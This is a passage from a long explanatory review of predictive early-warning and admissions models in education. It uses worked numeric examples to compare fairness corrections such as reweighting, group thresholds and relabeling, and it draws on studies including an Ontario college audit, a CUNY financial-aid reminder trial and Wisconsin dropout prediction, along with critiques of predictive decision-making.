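The argument depends on the college ranking each group separately and deciding how many students to take from each. With a single cutoff for everyone, a race-aware model could admit fewer underserved students, as the Virginia weight shows. American colleges have had much less freedom to use either method since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

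Researchers have simulated that change with models that predict whom a university would admit. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023), described earlier, found that underrepresented minority students made up 22.9 percent of the model's top group of 1,509 applicants. Removing race, gender and other sensitive attributes cut that share by 8.3 percentage points and the share of women by 8.5 points. The share of applicants with family ties to the university didn't change.

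*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) tested models that ranked applicants, using four years of applications to a selective university. Removing race made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully raising its academic merit, and had a larger effect than removing applicants' intended majors. The researchers also refitted each model many times on random resamples of the data. Whatever information the model used, at most 9 percent of applicants were consistently in the top 20 percent, so more than half of the places at the top depended partly on which past applications happened to be in the training data. Removing race increased this randomness for most applicants, including, on average, white and Asian applicants.

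These simulations don't test Kleinberg and colleagues' claim about predicting success. The admissions officers whose decisions trained the models could consider race, so a model without race reproduces those decisions less well. The models also only rank applications for review. Lee and colleagues assume that the order matters because a class can fill up before readers reach equally good applicants near the bottom.

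### Collecting the data only to audit

A college can keep race, income and disability out of a model and still use them to test it. An auditor matches the model's stored scores to a separate file of demographic data, then compares calibration and error rates between groups. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse.

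Georgia State's race-blind model is an example of one that went without such a check. Feathers (2020) asked for risk scores by race and gender in a public records request, *EAB risk score reports (Georgia State University)*. The university first replied that the system didn't track students by those categories. After Feathers sent back the advisers' manual, which described how to search by race and gender, the university said that advisers could see an individual student's race but that it didn't break down the scores that way. It would be safer to hide group data from advisers and let an auditor use it to check the scores.

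An audit can cover only the groups a college records. McConvey and colleagues could compare students at the Ontario college by age, gender, funding source and first-generation status, but those comparisons can't reveal bias by race or disability. Colleges often lack income data for students who never applied for aid and disability data for students who haven't declared a disability.

Small groups are hard to audit even with complete records. Suppose 20 disabled students fail in a year and the system misses 10 of them. The miss rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 72 percent. Combining five similar years would narrow the range to about 40 to 60 percent, if the college kept the same model and threshold throughout.

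## How well do statistical fairness corrections work?

If a model makes more errors for some groups of students than for others, a college can change the training data, the training method, or the model's predictions. Researchers have tested all three corrections on past student records. These tests can show how a correction shifts errors between groups, but not whether it affects students' grades or graduation.

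### Before training: reweighting the records

Reweighting changes how much each past student counts when developers fit the model. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* gives the usual formula. For students in group g with outcome y:

weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The bottom of the fraction is the actual share of records with that group and outcome. The top is the share there would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Suppose a college has records on 800 majority students, of whom 160 failed, and 200 underserved students, of whom 80 failed. Overall, 24 percent failed. The developers work out how many students of each kind there would be if both groups had failed at that rate, then divide by the actual number:

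| | Actual records | Records if both groups failed equally often | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, failed | 160 | 192 | 1.20 |
| Majority, succeeded | 640 | 608 | 0.95 |
| Underserved, failed | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |
| Underserved, succeeded | 120 | 152 | 1.27 |

They then fit the model to the weighted records, in which both groups fail 24 percent of the time. If biased grading had inflated the underserved group's failures, reweighting could undo some of the damage. But if 40 percent of these students really did fail, it teaches the model to underestimate their risk. That might suit a scholarship committee, but it would lead a tutoring program to overlook students who need help.

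Two other corrections also change the data. Balancing makes the groups the same size by copying records from a small group or dropping records from a large one. The disparate impact remover adjusts the predictors so that they have similar distributions in every group, which makes it harder for the model to use them as proxies for group membership.

### During training: a limit on the gap

Constrained training looks for the weights on the predictors that give the smallest error while also keeping a gap between groups within a limit. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, use a version for miss rates, which amounts to:

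minimize L(θ), subject to |miss rate in group A − miss rate in group B| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for its error and ε for the largest gap allowed between two groups' miss rates. Suppose one set of weights gets 150 of 1,000 students wrong and has miss rates of 40 percent for one group and 60 percent for the other. Another set gets 158 wrong and has miss rates of 50 and 51 percent. If the limit is 2 percentage points, the developers must choose the second set and accept eight more mistakes.

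They can't try every possible set of weights, so they need a way to search. A common one is exponentiated gradient reduction:

1. Fit an ordinary model and measure the gap.
2. If the model misses too many of group B's failing students, give those students' records more weight and refit.
3. Repeat, raising the weight further for as long as the gap exceeds the limit.
4. Combine the fitted models, usually by drawing one of them at random for each prediction.

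Because of the random draw, two students with identical records can get different predictions.

### After training: separate thresholds or relabeling

Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves the model alone. Lamba and colleagues describe a version for organizations that can help only a fixed number of people. For a college, it would work like this:

1. Take an earlier year's scores, for which the outcomes are known, and rank the students within each group by risk.
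2. Choose a cutoff for each group so that the system flags the same share of each group's failing students, and the total flagged equals the number of places.
3. Note how many places went to each group.
4. In the new year, give each group that many places, starting with its riskiest students.

The effect depends on whether the scores were right. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, every score was right, and the college flagged the 600 students with a 50 percent risk. Equalizing the miss rates with the same 600 places gives this result:

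| | Flagged, group A | Flagged, group B | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B | Failing students flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold | 100 | 500 | 64% | 17% | 300 |
| Equal miss rates | 300 | 300 | 50% | 50% | 220 |

The correction moves 200 places from group B students with a 50 percent risk to group A students with a 10 percent risk. If help works for one in five students who would otherwise fail, as before, the gap in success rates ends at 14.4 points, rather than the 12 points without the correction. Equalizing error rates can therefore leave a wider achievement gap than making no correction.

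Separate thresholds are more useful when the scores are wrong in different ways for different groups, as they were in Wisconsin and Virginia. If half of the students fail at a score of 40 percent in group B and 50 percent in group A, then cutoffs of 40 for group B and 50 for group A treat students with the same actual risk the same way.

Another method, reject option classification, relabels students near the threshold, where the model is least certain. The college picks a band, such as predicted chances of success between 40 and 60 percent, and decides which group is disadvantaged. Within the band, it gives the disadvantaged group the favorable prediction and everyone else the unfavorable one. Students outside the band keep their predictions. Predicted success is the favorable result for admissions, but predicted failure is the favorable one for tutoring, so a support program that copies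 the method without switching the two would take help away from the group it meant to assist.

Multicalibration tries to make scores accurate within many overlapping groups at once, such as first-generation women or part-time students over 25, rather than making error rates equal. The algorithm looks for any group and score range in which the average score differs noticeably from the actual failure rate, shifts those scores by the difference, and repeats until it finds no more such errors. If part-time students over 25 with scores around 15 percent fail 24 percent of the time, the algorithm raises their scores by 9 percentage points. This suits support programs because it addresses the problem of equally at-risk students getting different scores. However, it needs enough records in every group and score range to measure a difference reliably, so it can do little for a group of 40 students.

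### Tests on American and British students

Gándara and colleagues tried four corrections on the national survey data they had used to build models that wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students. Reweighting and the disparate impact remover changed the data, while exponentiated gradient reduction and a "meta fair classifier" changed the training. The meta fair classifier searches for the most accurate model that satisfies a chosen fairness measure. The researchers compared groups by statistical parity, false alarm rates, miss rates and equalized odds.

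None of the four corrections eliminated the disparities on any of these measures. With a random forest, reweighting barely helped. The disparate impact remover reduced the disparities for Black students in particular. Exponentiated gradient reduction did best, narrowing the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on all four measures, though it helped Hispanic students more. The meta fair classifier narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in the share of students predicted to succeed.

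Three of the corrections lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. The meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because a constraint normally makes it harder for a model to fit the data. We should be cautious about its results until somebody repeats them. If they hold, the method would be useful for tutoring, since it sharply reduced the number of white students who left without a degree after the model had predicted they would succeed.

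The corrections could handle only two groups at a time, so Gándara and colleagues put white and Asian students in one and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students in the other. A correction can narrow the gap between the two groups while leaving gaps within them. The disparate impact remover reduced the model's bias in favor of white students but only partly reduced its bias in favor of Asian students. The researchers didn't test any correction that changes predictions after training, because they expected worse results and thought colleges would be reluctant to alter a student's prediction based on her race.

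Balancing has produced mixed results. In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) studied 215 students taking Advanced Placement Statistics, a college-level course, at seven Indiana high schools. Their models predicted who would score below 3, the usual minimum for college credit, on the final exam. Before balancing, the models found only 32 to 42 percent of these students, on average. The researchers then copied records of students who were neither white nor Asian until the groups were the same size. The models became more accurate, but the gap between the groups in the percentage of students flagged grew significantly. Gaps in error rates didn't change significantly.

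When Cheng and colleagues also set separate thresholds for each group, the gap in flagging shrank significantly. The gap in the share of at-risk students flagged also shrank on average, but the change was statistically significant only for models that used background information alone.

This study is too small to settle much. About 25 of the 215 students were neither white nor Asian, and the researchers held back a quarter of the data for testing, so a test set drawn from the original data would include about six of them. One student more or less would change that group's rate by about 16 percentage points. The gain in accuracy may also be overstated, because the researchers describe balancing the dataset before preparing it for training. If copies of the same student's record ended up in both the training and test data, the models would have been tested partly on records used to train them.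 Lamba and colleagues avoided this problem by resampling only the training data.

Other reports also disagree about whether balancing reduces bias. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes research on dropout prediction in which neither copying minority students' records nor building separate models reduced bias, and both could make it worse for some groups. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) cites a study in which balancing made models that predicted student performance fairer. Balancing corrects only for a shortage of records, so it should help only where that shortage causes the bias.

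Studies also disagree about reweighting, even when they use the same data. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, predicted who would pass courses at the Open University, using records of 25,690 students. Reweighting and the disparate impact remover kept the gaps between groups small with little loss of accuracy. A correction that adjusted the scores after training reduced accuracy and left larger gaps by age, disability and neighborhood deprivation.

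*Accuracy Is Not Enough* also used Open University data in its audit of tutoring models, but found that reweighting changed almost nothing. Adversarial training had similarly little effect. In this method, a second model is trained to predict each student's group from the first model's internal calculations, and developers train the first model to prevent this. It nearly removed the gap in only one case, and there the model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.71.

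The two studies measured different things, which could explain much of the disagreement. Opoku and colleagues compared error rates at a fixed threshold, while the other audit compared how well the scores ranked students within each group across all thresholds. Reweighting can raise or lower a whole group's scores, which changes who crosses a threshold, without improving how well the model ranks students within that group.

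It's also unclear which error Opoku and colleagues made more equal. They say their measure ensures that at-risk students are identified equally in every group, but they define a correct positive prediction as identifying a student who passes. If that definition applies throughout, the corrections made false alarms (passing students flagged as at risk) more equal and may have done nothing for the at-risk students the models missed.

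### Six corrections at an Ontario college

The researchers in those studies could retrain their models, but a college that buys its model usually can't. In a study published in September 2026, McConvey and colleagues tested what such a college can do. They used their stand-in for the Ontario college's system, built from 168,550 records of students entering their first term (97,599 domestic and 70,951 international). The stand-in used 46 predictors available at enrollment and the same general type of model that the college's automated software had chosen. It predicted who would finish a program in the time allowed, counting withdrawal, failure and transfer as not finishing.

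They then treated the stand-in as locked, so they could see each student's score, group and eventual outcome but couldn't retrain the model or look inside it. They applied six corrections from outside, one at a time, and checked the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

McConvey and colleagues count predicted success as the positive result, so the table swaps their rates to match the definitions used here. The rates are for domestic and international students.

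| Correction | Flagged, domestic | Flagged, international | Miss rate, domestic | Miss rate, international | Predictions changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% | |
| One new threshold for everyone | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% | 942 |
| Scores refitted for each group | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% | 0 |
| Relabeling near the threshold | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% | 1,141 |
| Flipping predictions by "bias score" | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% | 76 |
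| Second model looks for biased predictions | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% | 706 |
| Group thresholds for equal flag rates | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% | 15,485 |

Without correction, the model missed more than half of the international students who would not finish. Refitting the scores for each group changed nothing, and the single new threshold took mostly domestic students off the list. No correction consistently improved the results across age, gender and residency.

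### Corrections aimed at the wrong group

Two of the six corrections, relabeling near the threshold and the second model, require specifying which group is disadvantaged. The researchers' versions of both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. For residency, that was international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students. Both corrections therefore increased predictions of success for international students, and the difference in flagging grew.

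The second model did the most harm. It estimated how each student's prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, and replaced the predictions that looked most biased. All 706 changes removed international students from the flagged list. The published rates imply that about 580 of these students did not finish. An adviser working from the corrected list would not have called any of them, although the correction was supposed to favor them. Repeating the procedure 20 times with different random starting points produced the same 706 changes every time.

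McConvey and colleagues reran both corrections, this time treating the group with the lowest predicted success as disadvantaged. Relabeling now worked as intended. The difference in the share of domestic and international students flagged fell from 16 percentage points to about 9, and the miss rates moved closer together, at 50 percent for domestic students and 46 percent for international ones. But the published rates imply that relabeling removed about 930 domestic students from the list, about 510 of whom did not finish, and added about 620 international students, about 280 of whom did not finish. The new list was shorter and missed about 230 more students who did not finish.

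The second model changed no predictions in the rerun, because its procedure works only when the disadvantaged group is also a minority. For age and gender, the disadvantaged group happened to be a minority, so a college that checked only those two would not have discovered the problem.

McConvey and colleagues point out that treating the group with the lowest predicted success as "disadvantaged" isn't a full answer either. That choice is natural for admissions, but in a support program the group losing out is the one whose at-risk students go unnoticed. At this college, that was the international students, so the relabeling should have flagged more of them. The rerun did, but only because it flagged everyone in the band who wasn't in the "disadvantaged" group.

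### Equal flag rates and very small groups

One correction set a separate threshold for each group so that the system would flag about half of each. The model had originally flagged between 8 and 25 percent, depending on the group, which McConvey and colleagues judge to be about what advisers can handle. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, flagging half would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. Half of the international students who would have finished anyway would be flagged.

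However, the researchers chose the 50 percent target, and a college could choose a lower one. The model flagged about 18 percent of students overall, and the college could use the same method to flag 18 percent of each group without giving advisers extra work. That would move about 1,600 places from domestic to international students, although about 34 percent of domestic students did not finish, compared with about 16 percent of international students. A college can therefore avoid overloading its advisers, but the objection to equal flag rates remains when one group needs help more often.

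The college's gender data combined non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing records into a single category of 154 people, 42 of whom were in the test data. The rates imply that 18 of the 42 finished and that the model wrongly flagged 6 of those 18, a false alarm rate of 33 percent, compared with 3 percent for women and 7 percent for men. With so few students, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 57 percent.

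The corrections did little for this group. The single new threshold and the relabeling each removed four of the 42 students from the list, one who finished and three who did not. Refitting the scores changed nothing because there were too few students. The group did have a lower miss rate than women or men, so in a support program its struggling students were more likely to get a call. The harm fell on students who were doing well but were flagged anyway.

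Small groups can also distort a correction for everyone else. The "bias score" method flips the predictions that seem most closely tied to group membership until the groups' rates are within a set limit, here 5 points. When applied to gender, it removed 4,842 students from the flagged list, roughly 3,400 of whom did not finish. The miss rate rose from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to 73 percent for men. Women's and men's false alarm rates were already within 5 points of each other, so the method probably made most of these changes to meet the limit for the 42 students in the third category.

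A college that tracked only the gap in false alarm rates would have seen it almost disappear. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the dashboard figures become more equal while the errors that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse.

### How far the Ontario results reach

McConvey and colleagues can't say whether their stand-in makes the same predictions as the college's real system, so its exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. They expect the general patterns, such as trouble with small groups, to recur. They also had no records of which students had received help.

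The study tests particular versions of the corrections, several of which the researchers had to alter. To equalize flag rates, they adapted a method originally used to measure how reliable predictions are in each group. They used a second model because a vendor's customers can't run the usual procedure, which checks what the original model would predict if a student's group were different. The misdirected corrections came from a rule about group size that another programmer might not have used. The results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong when a college adapts published methods than of how well those methods work with full access to the model.

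But adapting published methods is what a college in this position has to do. Some colleges buy finished products, such as EAB's Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, and others use software that builds a model automatically, such as DataRobot. Neither usually gives them control of the training, which rules out reweighting and constrained training. Adjusting the outputs requires numerical scores, so a college whose vendor supplies only red, yellow and green labels can't set its own thresholds. It also requires data on students' groups and past outcomes, and staff who can spot a correction going the wrong way. (Contracts can give a college more access, if it asks before it signs.)

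Some published methods are impractical to use on a college's data. McConvey and colleagues meant to test a seventh correction, called xOrder, but it works only with two groups, and the college's data had three gender categories and four age categories. They estimated that it would need months of computing time even for residency, which has two groups. The six corrections they tested handle one characteristic at a time, so a correction for gender could make things worse for older women without the college seeing it.

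### Where corrections have worked

Lamba and colleagues have the strongest evidence that corrections can succeed. They compared methods from all three stages on four real public policy problems in which an organization had to choose a fixed number of people or cases. Most methods worked inconsistently, but setting a separate threshold for each group consistently removed the targeted disparities. In related work, the researchers found little or no loss of accuracy.

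This doesn't contradict the invented example, in which equal miss rates meant reaching 80 fewer failing students. The size of that loss depends on who is near the cutoffs. It is large when the college swaps students with a 50 percent risk for students with a 10 percent risk, and small when many students in both groups have nearly the same risk. Lamba and colleagues also chose their measure to fit the decision, which was how to share out a limited number of places. They left out Fairlearn, a popular free toolkit, because it gives only yes-or-no predictions and so can't rank people for those places.

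Studies on general data disagree about the best stage for corrections. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) found that corrections after training were on average 2 to 5 percent less accurate than earlier ones with the same goal, and could treat similar individuals differently. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) instead found that corrections to the training data could greatly reduce accuracy. *FRAPPE* (2023) is more encouraging for colleges that can't change their models. The method trains a small add-on to adjust an existing model's outputs, and the paper reports results as good as those from building fairness constraints into training. The add-on needs data on people's groups for training, but not for making predictions.

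A correction during training has also worked on student data. Hu and Rangwala (2020), whose study Cheng and colleagues describe, used ten years of records from five majors at George Mason University to predict which students were at risk of failing a course. They trained a separate model for each group and penalized differences between the two models' predictions for the same student. This reduced bias both between groups and for individuals, while accuracy stayed relatively high. Unlike the Ontario college, they had full control of the training.

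### Better data instead of adjusted outputs

A correction applied to scores can't separate two students who have the same score. In the earlier example of 100 new underserved students with identical scores, a special threshold for their group could only flag all of them or none of them. Only more information about each student, such as their work in the first few weeks, could single out the 40 who would fail.

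Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving their models information in stages. The models started with only background information, such as race, gender, eligibility for subsidized lunches and earlier math classes. The researchers then added how often and how well students had practiced for the first unit's review assignment, and later for the second unit's. Before any correction, the models were least biased by race after the first assignment, when all four gaps were below 20 points. Bias rose again after the second, and accuracy didn't improve significantly at either stage. The study gives only weak support to the idea that more data on students' work reduces bias, and a much larger study would have to confirm it.

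The Virginia finding on first-term students gives the idea better support. Adding new data may also be easier than adding a correction when a college can't change its model. Staff at the Ontario college couldn't adjust the model their software had chosen, but they could give it new predictors.

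## Is predicted risk the right basis for giving help?

Even an accurate, unbiased risk score doesn't show how much help would change a student's chances. For students with a given record x, the benefit of help is

benefit(x) = P(graduate with help, given x) − P(graduate without help, given x)

A risk score estimates only how likely a student is to do badly. The effect of help on that likelihood is harder to learn, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without help.

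The earlier examples assumed that help works for one in five students who would otherwise fail, whatever their risk. On that assumption, 100 advising places would add 18 graduates among students at 90 percent risk, 10 among students at 50 percent risk and 2 among students at 10 percent risk. Helping the riskiest students would then also do the most good. But a student at 90 percent risk may already have stopped attending, or may owe more than any adviser can find for her. Here are different invented numbers for two groups of 200 students:

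| Risk without help | Underserved students | Better-served students | Graduates added per 100 places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 15 |
| 10% | 60 | 140 | 3 |

Without help, 42 percent of the underserved group and 78 percent of the better-served group would graduate. The college has 100 places and could give them to the students at 90 percent risk (a needs-based rule) or to those at 50 percent risk (an effectiveness rule).

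| Rule | Extra underserved graduates | Extra better-served graduates | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 0 | 0 | 36 points |
| Needs-based | 2 | 0 | 35 points |
| Effectiveness | 6 | 9 | 37.5 points |

The effectiveness rule gives the underserved group three times as many extra graduates as the needs-based rule, but it also widens the gap. Whether it does so depends on how many of the students at 50 percent risk come from each group. If 60 of those 100 students came from the underserved group, the effectiveness rule would narrow the gap by 1.5 points, compared with 1 point for the needs-based rule.

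A college might still prefer the needs-based rule because it thinks it owes most to the students with the worst prospects. But advising adds only 2 graduates per 100 places for these students, so the college could also consider other help, such as a grant or childcare, which might do much more.

### Reminders to renew financial aid

A trial at the City University of New York (CUNY) shows how much a student's risk can differ from how much they benefit from help. American students have to file a federal form, the FAFSA, every year to keep their financial aid. In 2017 and 2018, CUNY and the behavioral research group ideas42 sent texts and emails to randomly chosen community college students who hadn't yet renewed. The messages gave links, tips and places to get help. The other students got only their college's usual emails. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports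 that the reminders raised the share who filed by the June 30 priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017 and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018.

The researchers then asked which students CUNY should have reminded in 2017 if it could have reached only half of them. Because the messages had gone to randomly chosen students, the researchers could test a rule by taking the students it would have picked and comparing those who had received reminders with those who hadn't. One rule picked the students least likely to file without a reminder, much as an early warning system would. Another used a causal forest, which repeatedly sorts students into groups with similar records and measures how much the reminders changed filing within each group. The researchers tested each rule on students whose data they hadn't used to build it.

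| Which half gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
| --- | --- |
| Students least likely to file | Less than a third |
| Students picked at random | Half |
| Students with the largest effect, by causal forest | 68% |
| Students picked by the best rule | About 75% |

Sending text reminders to the students most at risk of not filing did worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think this is because a text message is a weak push, which works on students who are already close to filing. Students who had dropped out by the time the messages went out responded less. Reminding the students most likely to file did well.

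The best rule combined a forecast with the assumption that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount. If a reminder raises a 50 percent chance to 57 percent, for example, it raises a 5 percent chance only to about 7 percent and a 95 percent chance only to about 96 percent. The rule therefore put students with a moderate chance of filing first and those with a low chance last. Its success doesn't prove the assumption, and Athey and colleagues warn that the rule could do badly where effects follow a different pattern.

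The trial measured whether students filed by a deadline that wasn't binding, so it doesn't show who stayed enrolled because of a reminder. More intensive help may also benefit different students. In the Guatemalan trial described earlier, higher-risk students gained most, and the Nebraska scholarships had the largest effect on students who were otherwise unlikely to start a four-year program. So a college can't assume that the middle of its risk list is the right place to start. To learn who benefits from a particular kind of help, it has to compare students who did and didn't get it, preferably assigned at random. Most schools stop at estimating risk, probably because past records are enough for that.

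### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools need to score individual students. They fitted two models to the records of about 160,000 Wisconsin eighth graders and tested them on about 40,000 others. One model used everything on file. The other used only facts about the student's school and district, such as the school's average math score and the district's median income. They then took the 11 percent of students each model rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS labeled high-risk. Of the students the first model picked, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those picked by the school and district model.

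The researchers argue that helping either set of students would produce the same number of extra graduates. Their argument has three steps:

1. Assume that help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, close to their estimate for the high-risk label.
2. A student can gain the full 5 points only if her chance without help is below 95 percent.
3. Nobody on the school-based list had more than an 85 percent chance according to the individual model, so no place on either list would go to waste.

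The conclusion depends on the assumption that students at different levels of risk gain equally. If help works for one in five students who would otherwise drop out, 1,000 places would add 78 graduates if filled from the individual list and 64 if filled from the school-based one. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so helping 11 percent of them would take roughly 7,000 places, and the difference would be about 100 graduates a year. But if the help works like the CUNY reminders, the school-based list could do better. Its students had higher attendance (91 versus 88 percent) and higher test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues think they may respond better to help. No trial has compared the two lists.

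A school-based list also leaves out struggling students in strong districts. About 10 percent of students in the test data were missing from the list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where counselors have more time for them. That is plausible on average, but an underserved student in a wealthy suburb may not get that time.

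Giving money to the weakest schools would probably narrow Wisconsin's racial gap. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10 percent of all students who leave without a diploma. More than two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90 percent qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. The money could also pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which a school can't provide to individual students.

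The two lists are so similar because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in similar states, such as Minnesota or Illinois, but caution against applying it to places like New York City without further research.

### When is individual prediction worth its cost?

*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024), co-written by two researchers from the Wisconsin study, turns that study's argument into a general model. In the model, a planner with a fixed budget can either buy a forecast for every student and help the students predicted to do worst, or spend the whole budget on the worst-off schools.

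In a hypothetical state, half of all students need help. The share ranges evenly from 10 percent at the strongest school to 90 percent at the weakest, and the budget covers a tenth of students. If the state helps every student at the weakest schools until the money runs out, 86 percent of the money goes to students who need it. Even a perfect individual forecast is then worth buying only if it costs less than 14 percent of the budget. If the budget covered half of all students, the limit would be 30 percent, because the money would also reach schools where fewer students need help. If every school were alike, the limit would be 50 percent. Individual prediction is therefore most useful when schools are similar and the budget is large.

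The model can also assume that staff know which students in their school need no help. This is a reasonable assumption about teachers, and it makes school-level spending more efficient. But many early warning systems use records that schools already keep, so their forecasts may cost little. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the comparison to cases where limits on data, including privacy protections, make prediction harder.

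Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT*, reached a different conclusion about visits to tenants at risk of eviction. They used court records from St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States, to simulate sending caseworkers either to high-risk properties or to every home in the riskiest neighborhoods. Visiting only high-risk properties reached considerably more high-risk households for the same budget, though the simulation did not estimate how many evictions the visits would prevent. One reason is that a caseworker going door to door doesn't know which households to skip, whereas a teacher has some idea which students are struggling. Another is that eviction risk was spread more widely across neighborhoods than the city's segregation would suggest. A district should therefore check how concentrated its dropouts are before it gives up on individual scores.

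A college with extra money can also choose between better predictions and more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares what a small improvement in each would achieve. In the simplest version of the model:

gain from more places / gain from better prediction ≈ √(share of the variation in benefit that the model explains) / (share of students the college can help)

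If a model explains 4 percent of the variation and the college can help 2 percent of its students, the ratio is √0.04 / 0.02, or 10. The college should add places unless they cost more than ten times as much as an equally small improvement in prediction. The formula assumes that most people would gain from the help, that the planner knows the costs, and that the model predicts benefit, which few early warning systems do.

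*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines the same question for programs that try to find as many of the worst-off people as possible. Its formula can be applied to a college that wants to find the tenth of its students who are doing worst and has time to see a tenth of all students. If the college's model explains 20 percent of the variation in students' results, the college will find about 29 percent of the students it is looking for. Having time to see 15 percent of students would raise that to 39 percent. Improving the model to explain 25 percent of the variation, without seeing more students, would raise it to 32 percent. Better prediction helps most when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything, and the paper reports a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Most current systems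 fall in between, which suggests that a college with a working model should usually hire another adviser before it buys a better model.

Waiting for better data can also have a downside. For instance, a college might wait for first-term grades before flagging anyone. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) uses a simple model to show that individual predictions can improve over time while the ranking of who needs help gets worse on average, especially where inequality is high.

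These results come from simplified models, and the answer for a particular school depends on its own data. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, offer free software that lets an agency use its data to estimate how much it would gain from more places, more generous help or more information about people. They tried it on cash transfers in Ethiopia and job services in Germany. A budget is well divided when the last dollar spent on each option brings the same gain. If another $10,000 would add three graduates when spent on tutors and one when spent on data, the college should move money from data to tutors.

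### The case against predictive decision-making

Some critics doubt that institutions should make decisions about people this way at all. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight systems to study closely, including EAB's Navigate. They argue that seven flaws run through such systems:

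- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target outcome may stand in poorly for what the institution cares about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system will score.
- Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't fix unequal performance between groups.
- Giving people a real way to contest decisions uses up the time the system was supposed to save.
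- People may change their behavior to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in each of the eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show their systems aren't harmful. At present, critics usually have to prove harm. Narayanan, whose doubts about fairness measures came up earlier, is one of the researchers, so the two arguments are not independent.

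Of these flaws, gaming and appeals matter much less when a score decides who gets support than when it decides who gets a scholarship. Few students would fail a course to get a tutor, and a student who gets an unnecessary phone call has little to contest. The first flaw is the most serious for support programs. In the CUNY trial, for example, an accurate forecast of who wouldn't file would have sent the reminders to the wrong students.

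Some of the alternatives are not predictive optimization as Wang and colleagues define it. They say that a college that ranks high schools by their students' predicted performance falls outside the definition because it isn't making decisions about individuals. The Wisconsin proposal falls outside it for the same reason. An early warning system with a fixed rule also falls outside it, because it involves no machine learning. But a fixed rule can still use a poor target or lead to the wrong kind of help.

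### Compared with what?

The best reply to Wang and colleagues is that a school without a model still has to decide whom to help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends Johnson and Zhang's approach of comparing a model with what the agency would otherwise do, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". They studied how agencies give out housing vouchers and found that nobody had designed the priority categories around a specific result, and that the categories reflected a mix of aims, such as favoring local residents, meeting health needs and rewarding people whom officials considered deserving.

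Wang and colleagues agree that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials rarely test their rules. But they point out that agencies could test their rules if they chose to, and that well-designed formulas a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. This is a good argument against buying a complicated model but a weaker one against prediction, because a formula based on attendance and grades is also a forecast. A school that uses such a formula still has to ask whether the students it picks are the ones who would benefit.

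Earlier sections gave mixed evidence on whether staff choose better than a model. Teachers in Guatemala did as well without a list as with one, and advisers at Georgia State seemed to know things that weren't in the records, but staff caused most of the disparity in the Dutch grant checks.

Simple rules may also be good enough. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main problem in Wisconsin is a lack of help that reliably works, rather than difficulty finding the students who need it. None of the American trials described earlier compared schools using a fitted model with schools using a simple rule, so we don't know how many more students would graduate with the model.

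A presumption that models are illegitimate seems too strong for support programs, because the alternative may be a counselor's hunch or an unchecked rule. It is still reasonable to demand that developers justify their systems, and a school could meet part of that demand with little effort. It could compare which of the previous year's students the model, a simple attendance rule and the counselors would each have picked. This would show whether the model finds students the others miss and which groups those students come from, though not who benefits from help.

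### Help for everyone

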